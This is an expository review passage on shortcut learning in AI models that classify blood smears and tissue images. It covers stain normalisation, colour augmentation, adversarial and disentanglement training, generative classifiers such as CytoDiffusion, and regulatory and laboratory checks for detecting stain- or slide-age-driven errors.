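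The clearest test of how much normalisation reduces the differences between hospitals' images comes from tissue. Kömen and colleagues applied the Reinhard and Macenko methods to images from several hospitals and passed them through nine large pretrained encoders. A linear classifier could tell from the encoders' output which of two Dutch hospitals had supplied an image almost without error before normalisation, and with over 97% accuracy for most encoders after it. After normalisation, it could also identify which of five sources had supplied a lung tissue image with over 80% accuracy, where chance is 20%.

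Normalisation also raised accuracy in their tumour task when the hospital was strongly linked to the diagnosis. When the link was complete, accuracy on images with the reverse link stayed below chance. The newer encoders tended to carry more information about the hospital but were somewhat more accurate when the link was only partial. An encoder can therefore retain much information about the stain without making a classifier rely on it more.

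One study suggests that normalisation helps networks classify white cells from an unfamiliar laboratory. Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation*, retrained a network for each of eight outside collections. Average accuracy was 84% without Reinhard normalisation and 89% with it. The team calls this influence slight, though it removed almost a third of the errors. The task was to name cell types, so the experiment does not show whether normalisation removes a shortcut to a diagnosis.

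### Colour augmentation

Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images but keeps their labels. A leukaemia slide may then appear in any tint within the chosen range, so a network that relies on tint makes errors during training and learns to give the same answer across that range.

The range of random shifts has to be wide compared with the difference the shortcut relies on. Suppose old slides differ from fresh ones by 2 units of tint. If the developer shifts each image by a random amount of up to 2 units in either direction, a rule based on tint can still correctly classify slides as old or fresh 75% of the time. With shifts of up to 10 units, its accuracy falls to 55%, close to guessing.

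For models that diagnose a patient from many cells, the developer must apply the same tint shift to all of a patient's images. If each of 200 cells gets its own shift, the shifts nearly cancel out when averaged. In the example with shifts of up to 10 units, the average tint would again reveal the slide's age about 99% of the time.

Shifting the colours of the whole image together also leaves the contrasts between them intact. If storage fades one dye faster than the other, old slides will differ from fresh ones in the contrast between nuclei and red cells, and a network could learn that difference instead. The developer would have to vary the dyes separately, which is difficult with Romanowsky stains for the reasons described above.

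Some colour differences help to identify a cell, and a developer who varies colour too widely in training teaches the network to ignore them. A large random change of hue can make an eosinophil's orange-red granules look like a basophil's violet ones while the label stays the same. Chossegros's team examined the neutrophils that their network had misclassified and found that it tended to label those with purple granules as basophils, those with orange granules as eosinophils, and those with bluish cytoplasm as monocytes. These colours are valid signs of those cell types, although here they led to the wrong label. Heavier colour augmentation might have prevented some of these errors, but the network would probably have recognised fewer true basophils and eosinophils.

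A reasonable limit is the variation the laboratory finds among real slides of the same blood. The correct label does not change within that range, so the network loses nothing by learning to ignore the variation. Measuring it requires duplicate smears stained in different batches.

### Penalising stain information

Another approach changes the training objective, so that the network is penalised for keeping information about the stain. In adversarial training, an encoder turns the image into features, and two classifiers use them to predict the disease and the stain. The encoder's objective is to minimise

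*L* = *L*(disease) − λ*L*(stain)

where each *L* on the right measures a classifier's errors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The stain classifier is trained to make *L*(stain) as small as possible, while the encoder is trained to make it large. If training succeeds, the features contain nothing that helps to identify the stain, and even the best stain classifier can only guess.

The penalty causes problems when the stain is linked to the disease in the training data. In the old-slide example, a feature that responded only to leukaemia would still predict a slide's age correctly 90% of the time, because 90% of the leukaemia slides are old and 90% of the healthy ones are fresh. The penalty would so discourage the correct feature as well as the shortcut. Balancing the slides first removes this conflict.

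Müller and Berens tested adversarial training and several alternatives on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans, but not on blood. They arranged the training data so that a misleading cue matched the label in 95% of images. For the X-rays the cue was the patient's sex, and for the eye scans it was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. They rebalanced the data by repeating images with the rare combinations of cue and label.

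They also tried feature disentanglement, which splits the encoder's output into one part for the disease and another for the misleading cue. The training objective is then

*L* = ½[*L*(disease) + *L*(cue)] + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* measures how strongly the two parts, *z*₁ and *z*₂, depend on each other. One version of *D* is distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent. Another is mutual information, which a further network has to estimate. The table gives the AUC on test images in which the link was reversed.

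| Method | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works best. The results on eye scans support this, although the result for rebalancing alone varied by 0.09 between training runs. On the X-rays, where the cue occurred naturally, the combination was no better than rebalancing alone. Without rebalancing, distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays, and adversarial training got worse once the link exceeded 90%. Both results would be expected if the penalties also suppress the correct feature, but that would not explain why mutual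 information worked on its own.

The methods differed more in what the features contained. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still infer a patient's sex from the disease part of the X-ray features 67% of the time, compared with 54% when the team added distance correlation. The lower figure is more reassuring if the network will be used on data where sex and disease are linked differently. Mutual information separated the features about as well but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

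These methods are harder to apply to blood smears. Each needs a label for the cue, such as the stain batch, and can remove only a cue that the developer has thought of. Müller and Berens cite a warning from earlier work on COVID-19 X-rays that a model may switch to a second shortcut when the first is gone. The number of exceptions is also a problem, because 5% of a large X-ray collection can amount to thousands of images, but 5% of the 82 patients in the APL discovery group would be four people.

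In the kidney-tissue study by Daouk and colleagues, the strongest adversarial penalty made the network less certain but did not significantly change the scores for kidney damage. The team ran each image through the network 50 times, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. This variation rose from about 0.06 to about 0.5 under the strongest penalty. The study's subtitle, "Adversarial Penalties Hurt, Entropy Helps", therefore overstates its results.

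The penalty, a negative weight on the stain loss, also differed from the adversarial training described above. It apparently trained the stain classifier itself to make errors. Standard adversarial training trains the classifier to identify the stain correctly, and trains only the encoder to increase the classifier's errors. The study is therefore weak evidence against the standard method.

The alternative was to reward the stain classifier for being undecided. Its output is a probability *p*ₖ for each of the four stains, and the training maximised the entropy

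*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

which is highest when all four probabilities are 0.25. This needs no stain labels. Stain prediction stayed at chance, and neither accuracy nor certainty about kidney damage suffered.

The team concludes that the entropy term can remove stain information, but the experiment does not establish that. A classifier can output 0.25 for every stain by ignoring its input, even if the features still identify the stain perfectly. The team would have to train a new stain classifier on the features to find out whether they still contain stain information. The dataset also had no measurable stain shortcut for the entropy term to correct, so the study shows that the term was harmless there but not whether it helps.

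### Adapting to a new laboratory

A laboratory can also adapt a finished model to its own images. Chossegros and colleagues trained a network to sort white blood cells into six types, using images from Barcelona and Munich. They then retrained it on up to 100 labelled images from each new collection, a method called few-shot adaptation. For the smaller collections, they used about a tenth of the images.

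| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| New laboratory's images only | 48 |
| Barcelona and Munich only | 59 |
| Both, retraining only the final layers | 71 |
| Both, retraining the whole network | 89 |

A gain of 30 percentage points is impressive for a hundred labels, which take an expert little work. Adding Barcelona images to the retraining set reduced accuracy to 74%, which suggests that the network had improved by specialising in the new laboratory's images rather than by learning a more general rule.

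The retrained network did poorly on rare cells, which the average does not show. In the Raabin collection, where neutrophils make up 65% of the images, it found 98% of the neutrophils but only 36% of the basophils. In a large Munich bone-marrow collection, it found 28% of the monocytes and 13% of the basophils. The team also chose the retraining images by cell type and does not mention keeping the retraining and test slides separate. Some test cells may therefore have come from slides used for retraining, which would inflate the scores.

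Few-shot adaptation corrects for domain shift but can introduce a new shortcut. If the new laboratory takes its 50 example blasts from one leukaemia patient and its 50 normal cells from a healthy colleague, the network can learn to distinguish the two slides instead of the two types of cell.

Other methods try to find features that are the same in every laboratory. *Domain-invariant Representation Learning via Segment Anything Model for Blood Cell Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes one called DoRL. It adapts Segment Anything, a general program for outlining objects, to find the cell in each image, and paints everything else grey. A second network then learns to rebuild the grey-background image from incomplete features, with a penalty for differences between the two laboratories' average features. A simple classifier uses these features to identify the cell type.

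The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of an ordinary network (ResNeXt), an adversarial method (DANN) and the version of DoRL with the best overall average. The third collection, SYSU3H, has 331 images from a hospital in Guangzhou.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNeXt | DANN | DoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Munich | 96.4 | 82.4 | 94.3 |
| Munich | Barcelona | 19.6 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| Munich | Guangzhou | 13.5 | 16.7 | 27.6 |
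| Barcelona | Barcelona | 93.3 | 58.4 | 88.1 |
| Barcelona | Munich | 9.3 | 34.7 | 55.4 |
| Barcelona | Guangzhou | 0.8 | 14.0 | 33.7 |

Evidence about adversarial training on blood cells is rare, and these results are discouraging. DANN improved accuracy on the other laboratories' images but reduced it by 14 percentage points on new images from Munich and by 35 on new images from Barcelona. DoRL gained more accuracy and lost far less, but it still misclassified at least about two thirds of the Guangzhou cells.

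Differences in stain and camera may not explain all of the failures. The Barcelona images come from healthy people, so a model trained on them has had little chance to learn the immature cells in the Munich collection, which came from a leukaemia study. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose two of DoRL's settings by their average accuracy on the same three collections, and because the method uses unlabelled images from a second laboratory during training.

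The team built DoRL up in stages and averaged the accuracy over all collections and classifiers. Learning to rebuild incomplete features raised the average from 40 to 50%. Penalising differences in features between laboratories added only half a point when used alone, and painting the background grey added about one and a half. Together they brought the average to 54%. The grey background rules out shortcuts in the plasma, such as a tint left by the stain, but not shortcuts in the colour of the cell itself.

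### Choosing the class that best reconstructs the cell

Most networks learn only what separates one class from another. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like and then asks which class best explains a new image. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), in *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, built one called CytoDiffusion from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a program that generates pictures. It classifies a cell in five steps:

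1. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers.
2. The program adds a known pattern of random noise, ε, to the array.
3. For each possible class *c*, the network receives the noisy array and the name of the class, and predicts the noise. Subtracting this prediction would reconstruct the cell as a member of that class.
4. The program measures the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise.
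5. It repeats the process with new noise and drops a class once a statistical test shows that its errors are reliably larger than those of a rival.

The class with the smallest average error wins:

*ĉ* = argmin_c E[*w*ₜ ‖ε − ε_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²]

Here *z*ₜ is the noisy array, *t* sets the amount of noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction and *w*ₜ is a weight that depends on *t*. If the image shows a monocyte, giving the network the label "monocyte" should help it separate the cell from the noise. The error stands in for the probability of the image given the class, *p*(*x* | *c*). By Bayes' theorem, the class that maximises *p*(*x* | *c*) is the most probable class if all classes are equally common. They are not equally common in blood, so the rule may report rare cells too readily.

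The program tests each class at least 20 times before dropping it. It needs 42 rounds per cell on average, which takes 1.8 seconds on the team's hardware. At that rate, a count of 200 cells would take six minutes.

For training and testing, the team used four public collections and a new one, CytoData, from Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge. CytoData contains 559,808 cell images from 2,904 smears, all photographed with a CellaVision DM9600. Experts labelled 4,996 of the images and recorded how confident they were. Nine of the ten classes are cell types, and the tenth is for artefacts because programs that search a smear for cells often pick up debris. CytoDiffusion was 89.4% accurate on CytoData, compared with 87.9% for EfficientNetV2-M, an ordinary network. The 89.4% covers all ten classes, so it does not measure how often the model recognises artefacts.

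CytoDiffusion's advantage over competing models was larger on images from other equipment. The team trained one version on the Raabin collection and tested it on images from another microscope and camera, and on LISC, a collection that also differs in its stain. They trained another version on CytoData and tested it on images from an older CellaVision machine and on smears stained by hand. CytoDiffusion was more accurate than the competing models on all four test sets. The main result is an accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 73.8% for the best ordinary network.

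That comparison probably refers to LISC. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports nearly the same figures for LISC, with accuracies of 85.9% and 74.4% averaged over the cell types. On the Raabin images from another microscope and camera, the accuracies were closer, at 98.4% and 96.9%. LISC has just 257 images, so its larger gap amounts to about 30 cells. That gap was consistent over five training runs, but the runs reused the same images.

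The team tested CytoDiffusion on unfamiliar cells by leaving one type out of the training data and checking whether the model flagged it as abnormal. With blasts left out, it flagged 90.5% of them and passed 96.2% of the normal cells. ViT-B/16, an ordinary network, flagged only 28.1% of the blasts. CytoDiffusion's flagging is a useful safeguard against missing leukaemia, because in a count of 200 cells a healthy person would have about 8 flagged cells and a patient with 20% blasts would have about 42. These numbers apply to the laboratory that supplied the training images. A new stain could make normal cells look abnormal to the model.

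None of these experiments tested for shortcuts, although the team claimed that CytoDiffusion had learned the shape and structure of cells "rather than artefactual shortcuts". To support this claim, they asked ten haematologists to tell its generated images from real ones. The haematologists were right 52.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and agreed with the intended cell type in 98.6% of the generated images.

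The test proves that the pictures are realistic, but realistic pictures can still contain a shortcut. If the leukaemia slides in a training set were bluer than the healthy ones, a good generator would produce bluer leukaemia cells, which would look real because they matched the real slides.

A generative classifier can in fact be as vulnerable as any other. If the cells and the tint vary independently within each diagnosis, the evidence for leukaemia splits into two parts:

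log [*p*(*x* | leukaemia) / *p*(*x* | healthy)] = log-odds from the cells + log-odds from the tint

In the old-slide example, the tint of a fresh slide divides the odds of leukaemia by 9. A generative model that has learned the training images perfectly gives a fresh slide with blast-like cells a 39% probability of leukaemia, the same as the ordinary model does. But the generative model has to learn the cells as well as the tint, whereas an ordinary network might learn only the tint. This may make the generative model less dependent on a single cue in practice, and the preprint cites earlier work on other images to support this.

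The team's experiments could not have revealed the problem, because they involved naming single cells, and a slide's tint helps little with that task. CytoDiffusion does provide one promising tool for finding a shortcut. It can map how an image would have to change to count as another class. When the team mapped the changes that would make an eosinophil count as a neutrophil, the map highlighted the granules. If a model had learned to link tint with leukaemia, such a map should show changes across the whole image, including the empty background. A direct test would be to train CytoDiffusion and an ordinary network on the same smears, with the stain deliberately linked to the diagnosis, and then test both on smears with the link reversed.

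## Checks before and during use in the laboratory

When a laboratory starts to use a model, the developer may not know that the model still relies on stain colour or slide age. Regulators, the laboratory and the operator who reads the slides can each discover this before the model misleads a doctor. But most of their current checks suit software that identifies single cells, a task in which a slide's tint helps little.

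### What a US clearance tests

In the United States, a company can sell a blood-smear analyser once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA has cleared these analysers as "pre-classifiers", whose suggestions a skilled operator must verify (Kim, Hur and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Application of Digital Morphology Analyzers*).

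The FDA publishes the evidence behind each clearance. Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the CellaVision DC-1 covers an analyser for small laboratories, and its summary of the same title for the AI100 with Shonit covers a device from the Indian company SigTuple. Innolitics' *Method comparison study* reproduces the summary for a 2025 update that added suggestions about red cells and platelet clumps to the Scopio X100. The table gives the main comparison for each device, which for the DC-1 is the one on white cells.

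| | DC-1 | AI100 | X100 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The maker's older analyser | Manual microscopy | The X100 without suggestions |
| Sites | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Samples | 598 | 882 | 1,200 |
| Readers | Not reported | 2 per site | 6 in total |
| Stain | Romanowsky | Romanowsky | Romanowsky |

None of the three summaries breaks down the results by type of Romanowsky stain. All of them list interference testing as "not applicable". A company might have reported under that heading what happens when the stain is too blue or the blood has stood for a day.

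The DC-1 comparison would be especially poor at revealing an effect of stain. Both analysers examined slides from the same blood and the same staining run, so if the stain caused the same error in both, the error would count as agreement. Operators also corrected both sets of results before the company compared them. The AI100 study is more informative because its reference was a person at a microscope, who can often allow for an unusual stain.

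Repeatability tests do not protect against shortcut learning. In one such test, SigTuple scanned slides from 13 blood samples five times a day for five days on each of three devices. A program that classified slides by tint alone would do well on this test, because a slide's tint hardly changes in five days.

The DC-1 and X100 studies would expose a model that had learned slide age. Their samples came from the laboratories' daily work, so nearly all the slides would have been recent, whatever the diagnosis, and a model that associated old stain with leukaemia would have missed most of the leukaemias. But daily work supplies few cases of a rare disease. Kim and colleagues describe a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, a US standards body, that asks for at least 200 samples, including 5 to 10 cases of each defined abnormality. With five cases, a model that misses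 30% of the cases of some leukaemia still has a 17% chance of detecting them all. The guideline also allows a laboratory to seek out abnormal cases, but if those cases come from an archive, slide age will again be linked to disease.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, software that diagnoses leukaemia from a smear falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022, with later deadlines for products already on sale. The manufacturer has to demonstrate analytical performance, clinical performance and scientific validity (an association between what is measured and the disease). Showing an association does not rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut is also associated with the disease in the data the network learned from. The requirement would help only if the assessor asked what the network measures.

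The EU's AI Act requires the training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it requires developers to examine the data for biases that could affect people's health. The people who oversee a system must also be able to guard against relying on it too much. The amendment of July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as diagnostic devices.

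A table of slide age by diagnosis would be a sensible part of such an examination and would expose the old-slide shortcut. But the Act does not mention slide age or stain. A developer could show that the patients are representative in age, sex and disease without checking how old their slides are.

### Adopting an analyser

A cleared device may still use a shortcut that depends on a particular laboratory's slides. The International Council for Standardization in Haematology (ICSH) therefore recommends that each laboratory compare the analyser with its existing method, usually manual microscopy. The comparison should use at least 50 slides that cover all cell types, including abnormal ones (Kratz, Lee and colleagues, *Digital morphology analyzers in hematology*, 2019).

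Fifty slides are enough to reveal a large problem with common cells, but too few to reliably show that software misses cases of a rare disease. The leukaemia model in the imagined audit detected 65% of leukaemias on the hospital's current stain. If three of the 50 slides came from leukaemia patients, the model would have a 27% chance of detecting all three. A laboratory that wants to use software to diagnose a disease needs many more cases of it than the ICSH minimum would supply.

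The laboratory should also keep the software's original output. Kratz and colleagues criticise evaluations that analyse only the results an operator has corrected, because these measure how well technologists recognise cells on a screen. If the software mislabels a third of the eosinophils in smears prepared with the laboratory's stain and the operator corrects them all, the final results will not show the errors, and the laboratory would learn about the weakness only when an operator missed some of them.

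In another ICSH recommendation, Kratz and colleagues advise laboratories always to compare the digital result with the flags from an automated cell counter, and to do a manual count when the two disagree. The counter examines thousands of cells in liquid blood and raises a flag when some look abnormal. It does not use the slide, so smear colour and slide age cannot affect its result. A flag for blasts would therefore prompt someone to recheck a smear in which a stain-reading model had missed leukaemia. The check is less useful when there was a long delay before smearing, because the blood in the counter has aged too.

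The ICSH panel also lists situations that may call for a microscope, including samples from newborns or leukaemia patients and samples with suspected blasts, malaria parasites or fragmented red cells. It estimates that 10 to 20% of slides may need one. Most of the listed situations apply only when someone already suspects a problem, and a model that wrongly reported a smear as healthy would make that suspicion less likely.

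A published reply, *Comments on the ICSH review and recommendations*, argues that some of these limitations contradict studies the review cites, including two on blasts. It also disputes a warning that differences in cell size and colour often lead readers to count too many blasts, because the article cited for the warning does not conclude this. The warning may still be correct, but laboratories should treat it as expert opinion.

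### After a change of dye, stainer or scanner

A comparison made at installation applies only to the stain and equipment in use at the time. For the DC-1, the operator must run a cell location test at least daily and again after any change in the staining procedure or solutions. The laboratory stains a fresh slide of normal blood and checks that the analyser can find the white cells. This test would detect a stain so pale that the software overlooks nuclei, but not one that leaves the nuclei easy to find and makes the software misclassify lymphocytes as blasts.

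The ICSH panel considers the 50-slide comparison especially important when a laboratory moves from manual to automated slide preparation, which can affect the cells as well as their colour. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which automatic slide makers damaged more cells than manual smearing did, by amounts that varied between machines. Neutrophils seemed to lack granules and lymphocytes developed projections, both of which can resemble signs of myelodysplastic syndrome. A laboratory that only matched the colour of its new slides to the old ones would miss this damage.

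Repeating a 50-slide comparison for every bottle of dye would take a lot of work. If the model gives each patient a score, the laboratory can run a smaller test that checks only whether the new batch changes the scores. Suppose it takes 20 tubes of blood, makes two smears from each, and stains one with the old batch and the other with the new. It expresses each score as the natural logarithm of the odds of disease. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.5/√20, or 0.11. The test would then usually detect a change that multiplied the odds by 1.4. The slide-age shortcut in the earlier example changed the odds 81-fold, so a handful of pairs would have revealed it.

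Some of the tubes should come from patients with abnormal cells, since a new dye may affect blasts and normal lymphocytes differently. The same design works for a new stainer or slide maker. For a new scanner, the laboratory can scan the same slides on both machines, so that the blood and the stain stay the same.

The College of American Pathologists' guidance for tissue slides, summarised in *Digital pathology*, calls for separate validation when a new use differs materially from the one already validated. By that standard, a laboratory that has validated a scanner for counting blood cells would need to validate it again before using it to predict leukaemia.

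### What the operator can correct

On most analysers, the operator sees the white cells on a screen, grouped by the type the software suggests, and moves any misplaced cell to the right group. The DC-1 does not let the operator sign the result until every cell has a verified type. According to Kratz and colleagues, seeing the cells grouped by type helps. A monocyte among thirty lymphocytes, for example, is easy to spot.

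Human review of the images can correct a great many of the software's errors. Techcyte, which sells such software, has reposted the abstract of a paper on finding blasts. The software alone had a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 25%. After a person reviewed the images, these rose to 99% and 84%. The figures come from a brief abstract on the seller's own site, but they illustrate how software that clears few healthy samples on its own can become useful with an operator.

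Operators may also follow the software's suggestions, and the X100 study provides some evidence of this. Six readers graded 23 features of red cells on 200 slides each, first without suggestions and then, at least three weeks later, on the same images with suggestions. The software drew a dotted line around the grade it proposed, but readers had to mark a grade themselves.

The largest changes concerned schistocytes, which are fragments of red cells. The readers reported schistocytes on 254 of 1,015 slides without suggestions and on 390 with suggestions, adding them on 194 slides and removing them on 58. If the readers had only been inconsistent between sessions, they should have made about as many additions as removals, roughly 126 of each. Across all 23 features, they added 752 findings and removed 179.

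The suggestions are the most likely cause of this imbalance, but every reader worked without them first, so practice could have contributed. Giving half the readers the suggestions first would have separated the two effects. The extra findings may also have been correct, since a reader without help can overlook real fragments. In a supplementary study of 75 slides, two operators found schistocytes on 36 slides with the software and on 35 with a microscope, which does not suggest over-reporting. However, the two methods disagreed on 13 slides, and 75 slides are too few to be conclusive. A stronger test would include deliberately wrong suggestions and measure how often readers accept them.

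FDA's main acceptance criterion required 80% agreement for each broad category, so it did not reveal the weaker result for schistocytes. Agreement was 96% for the red-cell shape category as a whole but only 75% for schistocytes. The summary reports the schistocyte figure separately.

Operators correct some of the software's classifications. In a study of CellaVision's red-cell software that Kratz and colleagues review, operators moved about two thirds of the cells that the software had called schistocytes to other categories. But reviewing the images would not catch some false signs. In Shean and colleagues' experiment, drying slides on a heat block produced fragmented red cells. An operator would be correct to confirm those fragments, but the report would still mislead the doctor about the patient.

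An operator can also miss an error that is visible in principle. Kim and colleagues describe a patient with malaria in whom a microscopist found parasites in 6.3% of red cells, while the Sysmex DI-60 analyser found none on its first run. In ten further runs, it labelled a median of 0.05% of 2,273 red cells as infected, or about one cell instead of the expected 143 or so. An operator can check every white cell because there are few of them, but nobody checks thousands of red cells individually when the software reports no parasites, since laboratories use the software to avoid that work.

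### Why patient-level predictions are harder to review

A wrong prediction about a patient is even harder to notice, because there may be no misclassified cell to find. Suppose a model gives a 91% probability of acute leukaemia because the slide has an old tint. If the operator looks for blasts and finds none, they have good reason to doubt the model. But the model might have detected something real that people cannot see, as cAItomorph may have done with plasma cell neoplasms. Operators who rejected every prediction without visible evidence would discard such results, but if they accepted them all, they would also accept predictions based on shortcuts.

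False reassurance is the greater danger, because people with a negative result seldom get the test that would expose the error. The operator may also look less carefully after a negative result, or the laboratory may skip the review to save time. Even a careful operator may miss acute promyelocytic leukaemia, because specialists find its signs hard to read on a smear.

Regulators therefore should not treat such models as they treat existing analysers. Scopio classifies its software as needing only basic documentation, on the grounds that a flaw would not create a probable risk of death or serious injury, according to the company's summary published with the clearance letter (FDA, 2025). That classification is reasonable for software that suggests a red-cell grade for a technologist to confirm, but it would be hard to defend for software that can clear a patient with an undetected leukaemia.

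A laboratory can make the operator's opinion more independent by having the operator count the cells and record any suspicion before seeing the model's prediction. A disagreement would lead to a second reader or a genetic test. This check takes up the time that the software was supposed to save. It also fails when the same artefact misleads both the operator and the model, for example when blood has stood so long that its cells look dysplastic.

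### Monitoring a model in use

Most laboratories already run control slides. For the X100, the operator scans a standard slide every day and confirms that the software has located at least 95% of the white cells. The AI100 has a similar daily test. Reusing one slide is a good way to detect a failing lamp or camera, but it cannot detect a bad batch of dye because the slide is never stained with the new dye.

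The DC-1's freshly stained slide tests the day's dye, but it comes from normal blood, so for a leukaemia model it can reveal only false alarms. If a new stain made the model classify every patient as healthy, the control slide would still give a perfect result. To detect missed cases, the laboratory would also need fresh smears from leukaemia patients, but the cells in their leftover blood keep their shape for only a few hours.

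Tracking the colour of smears would show a change in the dye early. Kratz and colleagues mention a CellaVision tool called SmearChecker that assesses the intensity and colour of the stain. A laboratory could also plot the average absorbance of nuclei and red cells each day and investigate when it leaves its usual range. The average may change for harmless reasons, such as more patients with iron deficiency, whose red cells are pale. It may also stay the same while the software relies on a harmful shortcut. If one stainer handles the cancer ward's samples and another handles everyone else's, their stains can differ in colour every day without changing the overall average. Plotting each stainer separately would reveal the difference. Recording the time from blood draw to smear would help the laboratory check for another possible shortcut that colour measurements can miss.

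The rate of positive results is the easiest figure to track, but it is easy to misinterpret. In the imagined audit, the model flagged 94% of leukaemia patients and 42.5% of healthy people on the old stain, but 65% and 7.5% on the new one. Suppose a laboratory examines 400 smears a week, four of them from leukaemia patients. When it changes stain, the number of flagged smears falls from about 172 to 32. Staff would notice the drop but might welcome it, because almost all of the missing flags were false alarms.

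If the laboratory installed the model after the change, the rate would be steady at about 8% from the first day, and the chart would look normal even though the model missed a third of the leukaemias. A later fall in sensitivity would also be very hard to see on the chart. If the model began to detect half as many leukaemias as before, the weekly count would fall by about one, but chance alone moves it by five or six.

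To find missed cases, the laboratory has to examine smears that the model has cleared. In this laboratory, the model would clear about 368 smears each week, and about 1.4 of them would come from leukaemia patients. If a haematologist examined 20 cleared smears at random each week, it would take about 13 weeks on average to find the first missed case. Choosing cleared samples that the cell counter had flagged should find missed cases faster. The laboratory can also compare the model's earlier results with every leukaemia that a bone-marrow or genetic test later confirms, and record the stain, scanner and slide date for each case the model missed.
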